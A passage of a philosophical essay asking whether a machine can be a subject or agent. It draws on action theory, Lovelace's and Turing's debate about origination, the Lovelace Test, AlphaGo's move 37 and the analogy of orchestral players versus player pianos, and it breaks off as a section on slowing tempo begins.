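# Can a machine be a subject? Initiative, purpose and the attribution of agency

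## What it means to call a machine a subject

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* opens with this definition, but philosophers agree on little beyond it because they differ over what acting requires. The word also has a much looser sense. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest recorded use of "agent" in English, in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, referred to a force capable of acting on matter. Everyday speech keeps some of this sense. In *Agents and their actions*, Alvarez and Hyman observe that people say oxygen rusts iron just as they say beavers build dams. Machines are clearly agents in this looser sense. The disputed question is whether a machine can be a subject, meaning the one who does something rather than the thing through which someone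 else does it.

The question of whether a machine can be a subject arises even with a scheduled email. On Sunday evening, a woman writes a birthday greeting to her brother and sets her mail program to send it at nine on Wednesday. She is asleep on a plane when the greeting goes out, so we can ask whether she or the program sent it.

Most people would say that the woman sent the greeting. Philosophers of action explain this by the "accordion effect", which the entry *Action* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a man who flips a switch. The light goes on and alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. He has turned on the light and also alerted the burglar, because what a person does on purpose can also be described by its effects. In the same way, the woman who clicked on Sunday also sent the greeting that went out on Wednesday. It is harder to say exactly when she sent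 it. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) raises the same puzzle about when a man who pumps poisoned water into a house poisons the people inside. Lawyers have reached a similar answer about who sent a message. The 1996 model statute on electronic commerce from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) defines the originator as the person who appears to have sent the message or on whose behalf it appears to have been sent, which excludes the mail program.

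But suppose the woman had asked her flatmate to send the greeting. Anyone would say that the flatmate sent it on her behalf, and the mail program did what the flatmate would have done, with the same effect. Or suppose the software also drafts the greeting and chooses when to send it, using a record of when the brother usually reads his mail. Cases like this have already troubled commercial lawyers. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, the subject of a General Assembly resolution in December 2024, has one article on attributing the actions of automated systems and another on unexpected actions. Part of the reason, according to a UNCITRAL working paper, is that the outputs of some AI systems may be difficult to trace to the will of any particular party.

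Philosophers also use "subject" for a being that has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. We can ask whether a machine acts without settling whether it experiences anything. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) treats consciousness and agency as separate grounds on which an AI system might come to matter morally, but allows that the two may not be fully separable. If a desire is any state that represents how things ought to be and steers behaviour accordingly, a machine could have desires and feel nothing. But if a desire has to feel like something, an agent that acts on desires must be conscious. Here, "subject" means something that acts, and experience matters only where an argument about action depends on it.

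### The argument from initiative

Why does the flatmate count as a sender and the mail program not? The usual reason is that the flatmate can act on her own account and the program cannot. Written out, the argument is short:

1. An agent must have purposeful initiative: it must start something itself, for a purpose of its own.
2. A programmed machine only executes: it carries out steps that somebody else laid down, for ends that somebody else chose.
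3. Therefore a programmed machine is not an agent.

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could originate nothing. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, describes the current form of this idea. Computer scientists call a system an agent if it turns what it perceives into actions, and the goals of such a system come from outside. Philosophers, on her account, do not call a machine an agent until it can deliberate about goals it has set for itself. They object to the word "autonomous" on similar grounds, because an autonomous being, as the Greek *nomos* (law) suggests, sets the rules of its own conduct, whereas an automaton moves by itself but in ways that others have fixed.

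Spiegel herself is unsure that the line is sharp, because learning algorithms work fairly independently of the people who wrote them. This bears on the second premise. A program in the strict sense is a set of instructions that fixes, step by step, what a machine does with its input. But a learned system's behaviour depends on numbers set by training rather than by a programmer, so it is at least debatable whether such a system "only executes".

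The argument also has a gap, because it works only if merely executing rules out purposeful initiative, and whether it does depends on what "initiative" means.

### Three readings of initiative

Initiative can mean *starting unprompted*, or beginning an activity without a trigger from outside. Aristotle similarly characterised behaviour as movement whose source lies in the agent. This definition is hard to apply. Nothing outside the computer triggers the message at nine on Wednesday, because the clock is inside it, but the woman set that clock. Human beings also do many things in response to outside triggers, such as a ringing telephone.

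Initiative can also be read as *setting the goal*. On this reading, an agent shows initiative if it decided what its activity was for, even if something else prompted the activity. A goal that a maker or user gave a system is an assigned purpose, as distinct from the system's own purpose. Accounts differ on what makes a purpose the system's own.

Initiative can also mean *having a stake*. A being has initiative in this sense if it pursues a goal because something matters to it, so that it stands to gain or lose by the result. Some biological accounts of agency start with this sense, as it applies to an organism that must keep itself alive.

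Starting an action, setting its goal, working out how to achieve it and having a stake in the result usually go together in ordinary life, so people seldom notice that they are different. But they can occur separately. Suppose a manager orders a warehouse clerk to get a crate of vaccines to a clinic by Friday. She finds that the refrigerated van is out of service, telephones two hauliers, rejects one because its drivers stop overnight, and gets the crate to the clinic on Thursday. The manager prompted her to act and set the goal, and she may care about the clinic or only about her wages. Yet nobody would say that she was merely the manager's means of delivering vaccines.

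Small changes to the story produce the other combinations. If the firm requires a stock count and she does it every Monday without a reminder, she starts unprompted but the goal is still the firm's. If the manager asks her what to do with an empty storeroom and she decides to make it a repair shop, he prompts her but she sets the goal. If her own child is on the clinic's waiting list, she has a large stake in a task she neither began nor chose.

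If initiative means starting unprompted or setting the goal, the clerk lacks it when she ships the vaccines, and the first premise would imply that neither she nor the machine is an agent. A defender of the premise could reply that the clerk took the job, could have refused the order, and made the firm's goal her own for the afternoon by going along with it, whereas the mail program accepted nothing. This is a better argument than the original, but a different one, because it depends on whether a being can take up a purpose that comes from elsewhere. Its defenders then need to explain what taking up a purpose consists in.

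### What makes something an action

The most widely held account of action goes back to the philosophers G. E. M. Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this account, an action is something a being does intentionally, or brings about by doing something else intentionally, and doing something intentionally is closely connected to doing it for a reason.

Anscombe's test for an intentional action is whether a certain question "Why?" applies to it, the kind that asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the agent answers "I did not know I was doing that", but it still applies if she answers "For no particular reason", since she is then only saying that she has no particular reason to give. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach "strikingly social", which fits, since one person puts the question to another. The clerk passes the test easily, because she can say that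 she is telephoning a haulier to get the crate to the clinic.

Anscombe gives "I put it down because he told me to" as an example of an answer on the border between a reason and a mere mental cause. A recruit who drops his rifle at a shout is responding to something close to a mental cause, while the clerk, who thinks about her order for an hour, clearly has a reason. Anscombe also imagines that the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his "job of pumping". By her criteria, this answer does not make the poisoning intentional, but he still pumps intentionally. Acting on someone else's orders narrows the range of things a person does on purpose, but he is still an agent.

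Davidson added that the reason for an action must also be its cause. For him, a reason is a desire paired with a belief. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and know that Gus sells it, even if that isn't why he went. Davidson argued that the haircut is Larry's actual reason because that desire and belief caused the trip. Later philosophers, especially Michael Bratman, added intention as a step between desire and action, since a person can want to see a dentist for years without ever deciding to go.

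This theory does not specify where the desire must come from. Larry's wish for a haircut could have come from an advertisement or from his mother. On the standard theory, an agent initiates an action when its own mental states cause the action in the right way, which makes the first premise true but quite weak. The dispute is then about whether a machine has mental states at all. Daniel Dennett thinks it proper to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so yields good predictions, so on his view there is no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to a machine. Most defenders of the standard theory are stricter and require the right internal states with the right contents. Davidson, stricter still, thought that only human beings have the relevant attitudes, because having them requires language.

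Davidson himself pointed out a difficulty with the words "in the right way". A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that he need only loosen his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he did not let go intentionally. Harry Frankfurt argued that whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening matters more than what came before it. Kieran Setiya goes further and holds that guidance without initiation can be enough for intentional agency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If he is right, an argument that rests on who started the activity relies on something agency does not require. Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe take nearly the opposite view. They hold that the source of agency is a power to initiate, which an agent can use spontaneously,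 for no reason and with no prior intention.

### Beginning something new

Hannah Arendt, the German-born political theorist, required more than any of them. In *The Human Condition*, Arendt (1958) writes that to act is "to take an initiative, to begin", and she finds this meaning in the old verbs. Greek *archein* meant to begin before it meant to rule, and Latin *agere* meant to set in motion. What the agent begins must also be new, so that nobody could have expected it from what went before. People can do this because each of them was born as somebody who was not there before. They must also be able to speak, since a doer has to be able to announce what he is doing and means to do. Without speech, Arendt writes, "performing robots" would replace acting men. She means speech in which a speaker shows who he is, rather than the transmission of information, for which she thinks signs would often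 serve better.

Arendt seems to offer the argument from initiative its best support, but her account also creates difficulties for it. She separates action from labour, which keeps people alive, and from work, in which a maker shapes material to a model he already has in mind. A carpenter who builds a table to a drawing is therefore not acting in her sense, and neither is the clerk for much of the week. Her view of commands also supports the second premise less than it first appears to. In the oldest Greek usage, she says, an action had two parts: one person began it, and others joined in carrying it through. The leader and his followers depended on each other, and the followers were acting too. The division into a ruler who only commands and subjects who only execute came later, and she considers it a distortion.

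### Degrees of agency

One way to ease the conflict between strict and generous accounts is to stop looking for a single threshold. Long and colleagues start from a sense of "agent" so broad that it covers anything that senses its surroundings and responds, thermostats included, and then mark three more demanding levels:

- *Intentional agency* is the capacity to set and pursue goals by way of beliefs, desires and intentions, that is, states that represent what is the case, what ought to be and what to do.
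- *Reflective agency* adds the ability to form such attitudes about one's own attitudes, and so to endorse or reject them.
- *Rational agency* adds the ability to judge whether one's beliefs, desires and actions are justified, and to adopt principles as rules of conduct.

The clerk is an intentional agent when she telephones the haulier. She is a reflective agent if she asks herself whether she wants to be the sort of person who does whatever her manager says, and a rational one if she asks whether the order was right. The reflective level offers a possible account of how an agent takes up a purpose. Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a desire becomes a person's own, in a fuller sense, when she wants to have it and wants it to move her. On that view, an agent could make an assigned purpose its own by endorsing it. A drawback is that small children and most animals, who have many purposes, may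 never have any of their own.

Some social scientists think this discussion starts from the wrong question. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people grant one another in particular settings, along with the duty to answer for what happens, rather than a property that a machine or a person has to some degree. They also suspect that companies want the public to see their products as agents so that the products can take the blame. That suspicion is fair, and the scheduled message supports part of their theory, because a legal definition does settle who the originator is. But when people disagree about an attribution of agency, the reasons they give tend to be about who started the action, what it was for and who worked out how to do it. We can ask about these things without deciding whether the answers reveal a property of the machine or only the grounds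 on which people grant it a status.

### Four questions

For any machine that seems to do something, then, one can ask:

1. What starts the activity?
2. Where does its goal come from?
3. Who settles the means?
4. What, if anything, is at stake for the system itself?

The question about means matches none of the three readings of initiative, but the clerk's case is the reason for including it. When managers praise an employee for showing initiative, they often mean the kind of thing the clerk did when the van broke down.

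The first two questions get much the same answers for the clerk and the mail program. Another person's instruction set each of them going, and the goal was also another person's. They differ in the means and the stake. The clerk worked out the means for herself, while the woman and the software's designers fixed the program's means in advance. The clerk also has at least her wages to think of, whereas the mail program loses nothing if the greeting never arrives. Software that picks the hour and drafts the greeting comes closer to the clerk on means, but it still has nothing at stake.

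## The Analytical Engine and AlphaGo: can a machine originate anything?

The scheduled greeting easily fits the view that machines only carry out instructions, because people had settled everything beforehand. It is harder to say who did what when a machine produces something nobody had thought of. People who deny that this can ever be the machine's own doing often quote Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark about the Analytical Engine, which the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed but never built. Fewer people quote the passage in the same notes where she imagines the engine composing music.

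### What Lovelace wrote

Babbage's earlier design, the Difference Engine, could only add, but addition is enough for many tables. The gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. A machine that starts with the right numbers can therefore extend the table of squares indefinitely by adding. The Analytical Engine was to perform all four operations of arithmetic in whatever order its user required. It would store numbers on columns of discs. Punched cards, which Babbage borrowed from the Jacquard loom for weaving patterned cloth, would determine which operation came next and which columns supplied the numbers.

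Babbage lectured on the design in Turin in 1840. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer and later prime minister of Italy, published an account of it in French two years later. Lovelace translated the account and added notes about three times its length. Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage* opens by dividing mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows precise and invariable laws, and a part that requires reasoning. Babbage meant the engine to take over the mechanical part.

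Lovelace's remark about music, in Note A of her *Notes by the Translator*, illustrates a point about operations. She defines an operation as any process that changes how two or more things are related, and numbers are only one kind of thing. The engine could also work on other things if somebody could express their relations in a form that suited it. For example, if the relations between pitched sounds in harmony could be expressed this way, the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length or complexity.

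Lovelace makes the denial in Note G, which opens by warning against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. People tend to overrate a new thing, she writes, and then undervalue it when they discover their mistake. She says the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It will carry out any task that people can give it orders for. It can follow a mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate mathematical truths, and its purpose is to help us in "making available what we are already acquainted with".

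The two passages are consistent if Lovelace was not denying that the engine could produce something new. The engine might produce music that nobody had heard before, but a person would have had to supply the theory of harmony. Similarly, according to Note F, the engine could compute a result that nobody had ever worked out, provided that somebody knew the series of operations. Her example is a set of about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the moon's motion. Several astronomers had calculated them, but their results agreed exactly for only 101, so the engine could have produced results that the astronomers did not know. Lovelace also imagines people inventing arbitrary laws and running the engine on them to get numbers they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she doubts that this would be more than a "philosophical amusement".

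Lovelace's worked example in Note G is a procedure for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many branches of mathematics. She uses a complicated formula where simpler ones would do, to show the engine's powers. At operation 7 the engine gets either zero or a larger number. If it gets zero, it stores the result and then stops or starts again. Otherwise it continues. Its path depends on a result that nobody needs to know in advance, but she has specified both branches.

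So a person would start the engine, and Lovelace chose both the goal and the means, including the roundabout formula. Nothing was at stake for the engine. The premise that a programmed machine only carries out steps somebody else laid down is true of this machine, but that doesn't make it true of every machine. Lovelace's sentence is only about the Analytical Engine.

### Turing's replies

The mathematician Alan Turing called her sentence "Lady Lovelace's Objection". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with whether a computer could pass for a human in a typed conversation. He then answered a series of objections, including hers.

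Turing begins with what Lovelace could have known. The physicist Douglas Hartree had pointed out that her remark does not rule out building a machine that learns, and Turing agrees. He adds that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the engine could too, given a suitable program. This does not show that any computer can, but it does mean that her defenders cannot accept that modern computers originate things and still claim that the engine's design was too primitive to do so.

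A variant of Lovelace's objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replies that nobody can be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of applying familiar rules. He claims only that this parries the objection for a moment, which seems right. If having had a teacher ruled out originality, no human being would ever have originated anything. But teachers do not normally write out every step their pupils will take, whereas Lovelace did this for the Engine's calculation of the Bernoulli numbers. The comparison with human education is therefore a poor defence of the Analytical Engine, but a better one of machines that learn.

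Turing thinks a better version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he can answer it directly. Machines surprise him all the time, since he calculates hastily, assumes that the voltage in one place must be the same as in another, and is often wrong. He expects a critic to reply that the surprise comes from his own creative mental act and is no credit to the machine. He answers that being surprised takes such an act whether the cause is a man, a book or a machine. However, the example of the book helps the critic, because a book may surprise its reader on every page even though its author originated the contents.

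Turing's next argument is better. He thinks philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. This is false, so working out consequences is valuable. Lovelace could have accepted this, as her example of the moon shows.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. Given one sixteen-figure number, it answered with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. The machine was unpredictable to anyone who did not know the program, yet it was only following Turing's instructions. Unpredictability is therefore a poor sign of initiative. In a 1951 radio broadcast, however, Turing said he would be inclined to credit a machine with originating something if its program led it to do something interesting that people had not anticipated.

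Turing's last reply is about learning. He suggests that instead of writing a program to imitate an adult mind, we could write a simple one to imitate a child's and then educate it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever led up to them, and punishments would make it less likely. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, so Turing says it seems strange to claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

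Turing considers how a machine could change its rules by learning, when those rules are supposed to describe how it will behave whatever happens to it. He answers that the machine has fixed rules which govern how other, temporary rules change, and he compares the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States. Learned systems today are similar in that the training procedure is fixed while the numbers it sets change. Nobody has written down the steps by which such a system does its task.

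I take this to be Turing's strongest reply, although he had almost no evidence for it. He had taught one child machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success. His reply is also incomplete, because he describes learning as a search for behaviour that "will satisfy the teacher", which means the pupil finds the means but the teacher still sets the goal. Hilary Putnam later used learning in an argument about whether robots can act. Whether training can give a system goals of its own is a separate question, which depends on what makes a purpose one's own.

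Turing also thought it wise to give a learning machine a random element. Randomness helps in searching for solutions, but does not by itself give a machine initiative. As the physicist Briegel (2018) writes in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, it would merely turn an agent from the slave of a deterministic program into the slave of a random one. Briegel thinks randomness has a different effect when it works on memory. His model agent stores short episodes of what it has perceived and done. When something happens, the agent moves at random from one episode to another and sometimes combines them into episodes that never took place. It acts when it reaches an episode with a certain feature, and rewards then change how likely one episode is to follow another.

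Briegel says that such an agent acts under the influence of ideas it has generated itself. That is a fair description of how the agent gets its options. In the simple version of the model, however, rewards determine which ideas last, and the agent does not choose what earns a reward.

### Surprising someone and originating something

Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, thinks Turing answered a question Lovelace had not asked. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), she calls his translation of originality into surprise "peculiar". Lovelace never mentions surprise in her notes, and surprise is neither sufficient nor necessary for originality. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything, and a mathematician's friends may not be at all surprised when she proves an original theorem. I think this is a good objection to Turing's reply about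 surprise, but it doesn't address his reply about learning.

Delacroix argues that originating something requires creative autonomy, the ability to question and change the rules one has received, which she distinguishes from the operational autonomy of a pupil who has mastered long division. It also requires interpreting the expectations one shares with other people, and challenging those expectations in a way that other people can still understand. Here she draws on Arendt, for whom a new beginning needs others who can make sense of it. Delacroix concludes that the learning machines of 2021 lacked the ability to interpret shared expectations.

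Her account fits a composer who gives up traditional harmony and still finds an audience. It seems too strict for a student who finds a much shorter proof of a known theorem. The student changes no rules and may not care what anybody expected, but most mathematicians would say the proof was the student's own.

### The Lovelace Test

Another way to decide whether a machine originated something is to ask whether its designer can explain the result. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a test of this kind in 2001. They complained that Turing's test had led people to build programs that merely trick whoever talks to them. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out the conditions of their test. An artificial agent *a*, designed by a person *h*, passes if and only if:

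- *a* outputs *o*;
- *a* arrived at *o* through processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error;
- neither *h* nor anyone with *h*'s knowledge and resources can explain how *a* produced *o*.

*The Lovelace Test Responds* quotes an example that helps explain the second condition. A robot in a car factory mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a bumper, and some designers see the beginnings of a new kind of car in the result. Nobody would say that the robot originated it.

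The third condition is more problematic. Riedl reports the criticism that no machine could ever satisfy it, because anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. The criticism would also apply to learning systems, since the designer could work out what data had led to the result. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) is more optimistic about models that learn without supervision, arguing that no human expert is behind what they produce. But it also requires a system to be able to tell itself apart from its creator and claim the product as its own.

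It is hard to see why a machine should have to meet the third condition, even if it could. If neuroscientists discovered exactly how a composer's brain had arrived at a melody, she would still have written it. Similarly, a program could find a new proof and fail the Lovelace Test because its designers could trace every step of the search. The failure would show that the designers understood the program, but the program could still be inventive. A pass would be no more informative, because it could become a fail if researchers later found a better way to examine the system, even if the system itself had not changed.

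Riedl's replacement drops the requirement that nobody can explain the result. A human evaluator asks for a particular kind of work and sets conditions for it. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens carry off the boy and the girl must save the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects any request that an average person could not meet. Each evaluator adds conditions until the system fails, and the system's score is the average number of challenges it passes. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) suggests a similar test for pictures, which compares a machine with a human artist given the same instructions.

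In 2014 no story-writing system could pass Riedl's test, whereas a current language model writes such stories on request. But the test measures how well a machine carries out an order, and Lovelace had said that the Analytical Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to do. An order can now leave more open. Lovelace had to specify every operation for computing the Bernoulli numbers, while Riedl's evaluator can ask for a story in which a cat helps to save the world without knowing how the cat might do it.

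### Move 37

The best-known example of a machine finding something its makers could not have told it to do comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

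On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Strong players generally avoided this kind of move so early in the game because it seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. One commentator at first thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply and later lost the game.

Silver and colleagues had described an earlier version of the program in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). It had three main parts:

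- The *policy network* gave each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from games on an internet server. A copy of the network then improved by playing against other versions of itself.
- The *value network* estimated from a position which side was likely to win. It learned this from positions in games that the program had played against itself.
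- The *tree search* tried out possible continuations before each move. It used the policy network to decide which moves to look at, and the value network, together with quick simulated games, to judge where they led.

At each point in the search, the program followed the move with the highest total of two quantities. In simplified form, the total was

*Q* + *cP*/(1 + *N*).

Here *Q* is the average result of the continuations the program has tried after that move. *P* is the probability from the policy network, *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *c* grows as the search goes on. The search therefore tries likely human moves early. It tries an unlikely move later, but if the continuations after it turn out well, *Q* rises and the search returns to it more and more often. Finally, the program plays the move it has tried most.

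David Silver, who led the research, told *Wired* after the match that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in ten thousand. The figure came from a network that predicts human moves, so it does not show that the program knew its move was original. It does show that AlphaGo was not simply imitating the games it had learned from, because its search chose a move to which that network gave a very low probability.

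DeepMind gave the program the rules, the human games, the search method and the goal of winning, but not the move itself. Because its designers had rewarded it for winning and not for winning by a large margin, AlphaGo often gave up a few points when it was ahead to make the win safer, playing moves that looked weak to human experts. The human games turned out to be unnecessary. In 2017 DeepMind trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which had the same goal of winning but started with no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. It learned entirely by playing against itself, and it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

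Delacroix denies that AlphaGo originated anything with move 37. The move was one of many that the rules allow, and in her view the Go experts did the originating when they saw that it called their shared assumptions about strategy into question. But every move a human has played was also allowed by the rules. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected 78th move, and AlphaGo had put the chance of that move at about one in ten thousand, as it had for move 37. The commentators had to work out why Lee's move was so good, but nobody suggests that they originated it.

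If Lee originated his move and AlphaGo did not originate its own, the difference must lie outside the moves. Lee had taken up Go, had agreed to the match and badly wanted to win. AlphaGo had done none of these things, and losing the fourth game did it no harm. The two therefore differed in where the goal came from and in what was at stake. In terms of who chose the means to that goal, however, AlphaGo is much closer to Lee than to the Analytical Engine.

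The result of the Lovelace Test is unclear in this case because the test does not specify which sort of explanation counts. DeepMind's researchers could explain how the networks and the search led to the move, but they could not give a short account, of the kind a Go teacher would want, of why the value network gave the resulting position a favourable score.

Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's programmers, sat opposite Lee, read the program's moves from a screen and placed the stones. His part was purely mechanical, and although he was a strong amateur player, nobody credits him with move 37. In a sense, the whole team that built AlphaGo deserves some credit for the move, as a teacher does for a pupil's success, but none of them chose that point on the board, and none of them could have beaten Lee.

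### Who chose the problem

The goal in Go is the same in every game, but much of a good researcher's skill lies in choosing the problem. So when an AI system gets the credit for a discovery, it is worth asking who chose the problem.

In mathematics it is sometimes easy to separate what a machine contributed from what people did. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. The examiners chose the problems, and the model had to find the solutions.

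People can also choose the problem when a machine finds an answer that nobody knew. The cap set problem is to find the largest number of points one can pick in a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. Google DeepMind's system FunSearch uses a language model to write many small programs and keeps the best. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) reports that FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. Nobody could have told the system how to build the new set, because nobody knew how. But mathematicians had studied the problem for decades, and the researchers picked it for FunSearch and wrote the program that scored its attempts.

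A proof can be original even when somebody else set the problem. In 1939 George Dantzig, a graduate student at Berkeley, arrived late for a statistics lecture and copied two problems from the blackboard. He took them for homework, found them rather harder than usual and handed in his solutions some days later. They were famous unsolved problems. Dantzig originated the proofs, although he had not chosen the problems and believed they were assigned.

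The distinction between finding means and setting goals is also not entirely sharp, because one goal can be a means to another. A mathematician who wants to prove a theorem may set herself the goal of first proving a simpler statement that would help. The warehouse clerk did the same when she decided to find a haulier whose drivers did not stop overnight. A system that finds a long proof may also have to work out which intermediate results would be useful. It then sets some of its own goals in a limited sense, but the goal they serve still comes from someone else.

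Much can depend on the history of a problem. Suppose a company announces that its language model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a research group objects that it had studied the system for years and had shared its findings with the model.

If the group is right, it chose the problem long before the model was involved. The credit left for the model would then depend on what the researchers had shared with it. If they had given it the central finding, the model would have done little more than make available what people were already acquainted with, in Lovelace's phrase. If they had given it puzzling data and the model had worked out what the enzymes do, its position would be more like Dantzig's. We could decide between these possibilities only by knowing what the group told the model, when, and what the model added, not from a general view about whether machines can originate things.

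Machines can also choose problems, at least in a modest way. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that proposed conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never greater than the number of points in the largest group that has no lines between its members. The mathematician Fan Chung proved it in 1988.

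As a defender of the argument from initiative will point out, Fajtlowicz wrote the rules that determined which conjectures Graffiti kept, so the program's purpose was assigned. But Chung's teachers and colleagues presumably did much to shape her sense of which problems were worth her time, which is Turing's point about the seed planted by teaching. If her purpose was still her own and Graffiti's was not, then having a purpose of one's own takes more than choosing a problem.

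## The orchestral player and the player piano: carrying out another person's plan

Fan Chung chose to work on Graffiti's conjecture, but many people choose far less about their work. A violinist at the back of the second violins in a professional orchestra, for example, plays notes the composer chose, in a programme the management chose. The section leader decides which notes she plays with an up-bow, and the conductor sets the speed. If she does her job well, nobody in the audience can tell her sound from that of the dozen players around her, but nobody doubts that she is playing the violin.

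A player piano also produces notes that somebody else chose. A paper roll with holes in it passes over a metal bar with a row of openings, one for each note. When a hole reaches an opening, air flows through and sets off a small bellows, which works the hammer for that note. Hardly anyone would call the piano an agent, and the usual reason is that it only carries out the plan in the roll. But this reason seems to count against the violinist too, because she is also carrying out somebody else's plan. If she is an agent and the piano is not, the difference must be something other than having a plan of one's own.

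The musicologist Montague (2014) notes in *Agency and Creativity in Music Performance* that "agent" can mean someone who acts and also someone who acts for someone else. An estate agent who sells a house for its owner is both. The violinist, like the warehouse clerk, acts while serving somebody else's purpose, so we need some other account of what a programmed machine lacks.

### The performer as the composer's instrument

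Some composers have nevertheless thought of performers as little more than instruments. *Poetics of Music in the Form of Six Lessons*, based on lectures Stravinsky gave at Harvard in 1939 and 1940, separates execution from interpretation. Execution is "the strict putting into effect of an explicit will" and adds nothing to what that will commands. Interpretation is the wider task of conveying the music to a listener, within limits that the performer accepts or sets for himself. Every interpreter must also be an executant, but an executant need not be an interpreter. Stravinsky thought most interpreters were bad. He wanted performers to submit to the work, and he complained of players who speed up whenever the music gets louder and of conductors who talk about "their" Fifth or Seventh as a chef talks about his special dish.

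In the 1920s Stravinsky also tried doing without performers, arranging many of his pieces for the player piano made by the Paris firm Pleyel. He explained in his autobiography that he had hoped to stop future interpreters from distorting his music.

The pianist Paul Wittgenstein, who had lost his right arm in the First World War, commissioned a concerto for the left hand from Maurice Ravel and then altered the solo part. According to the pianist Marguerite Long, Wittgenstein wrote to Ravel that performers must not be slaves, and Ravel replied that performers are slaves.

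The musicologist Leech-Wilkinson, in *The Changing Sound of Music*, traces this attitude to about 1800. Before then, musicians treated a score as a partial record of a piece and a convenient aid to playing it. Later they began to think of pieces as lasting works, rather like paintings, and of the score as the music itself. Composers began to write down details they had left to performers, and a performance became an attempt to do the work justice.

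Even Stravinsky and Ravel treat performers as agents. Ravel called performers slaves, but a slave acts, although under orders. Stravinsky says that an executant may play his part willingly or grudgingly, and a player piano can do neither. He accuses bad interpreters of sins and betrayals and speaks of the performer's moral responsibility, which makes sense only if the performer acts. He is complaining about what performers do with their freedom, and a player piano suited him because it had none.

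### What a score leaves open

Other writers reply that even an obedient performer must decide a great deal. Stravinsky himself concedes that the most careful notation leaves "hidden elements that defy definition", which the player must supply from experience and intuition.

The philosopher Stephen Davies compares musical works by how much they prescribe. A *thin* work, such as a song with a tune and some chords, leaves most of what we hear to the performers. A *thick* work, such as a Mahler symphony, prescribes much more but still not everything. The player-piano studies of the American composer Conlon Nancarrow are at the far end. Nancarrow punched the holes in the rolls himself, and the piano played them without a pianist, so no decisions were left to a performer.

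Recordings show how much pianists decide for themselves when playing from the same score. One bar of a Chopin mazurka contains three notes of equal written length. Leech-Wilkinson reports that Ignacy Friedman, in a 1930 recording, gave them lengths in the ratio 2:5:4. In *A microcosm of musical expression*, Repp (1998) measured the timing of the first five bars of a Chopin étude in 115 commercial recordings. He found at least four independent strategies, such as slowing down a good deal at the end of each melodic gesture or holding the first downbeat for an extremely long time.

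Performers also deliberately depart from scores. Pianists often play the first movement of Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata much more slowly than his metronome marking requires. Montague uses these slower performances to argue against the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who held that a proper performance must follow every marking exactly.

The violinist differs from the player piano partly because she fills some of the gaps in a score, while the piano fills none. This cannot be the whole difference, because she would still be playing if she had almost no gaps to fill. She already has far less room for choice than Friedman had, and a fussy conductor can take most of it away by prescribing the length and loudness of every note. A machine can also fill gaps that its programmer leaves.

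### Slowing down from 120 to 60

Many pieces of music slow down at the end. Suppose the tempo of one piece should fall from 120 beats a minute to 60 over the last few bars, so that the beat lengthens from half a second to a full second. There are at least three ways to do this.

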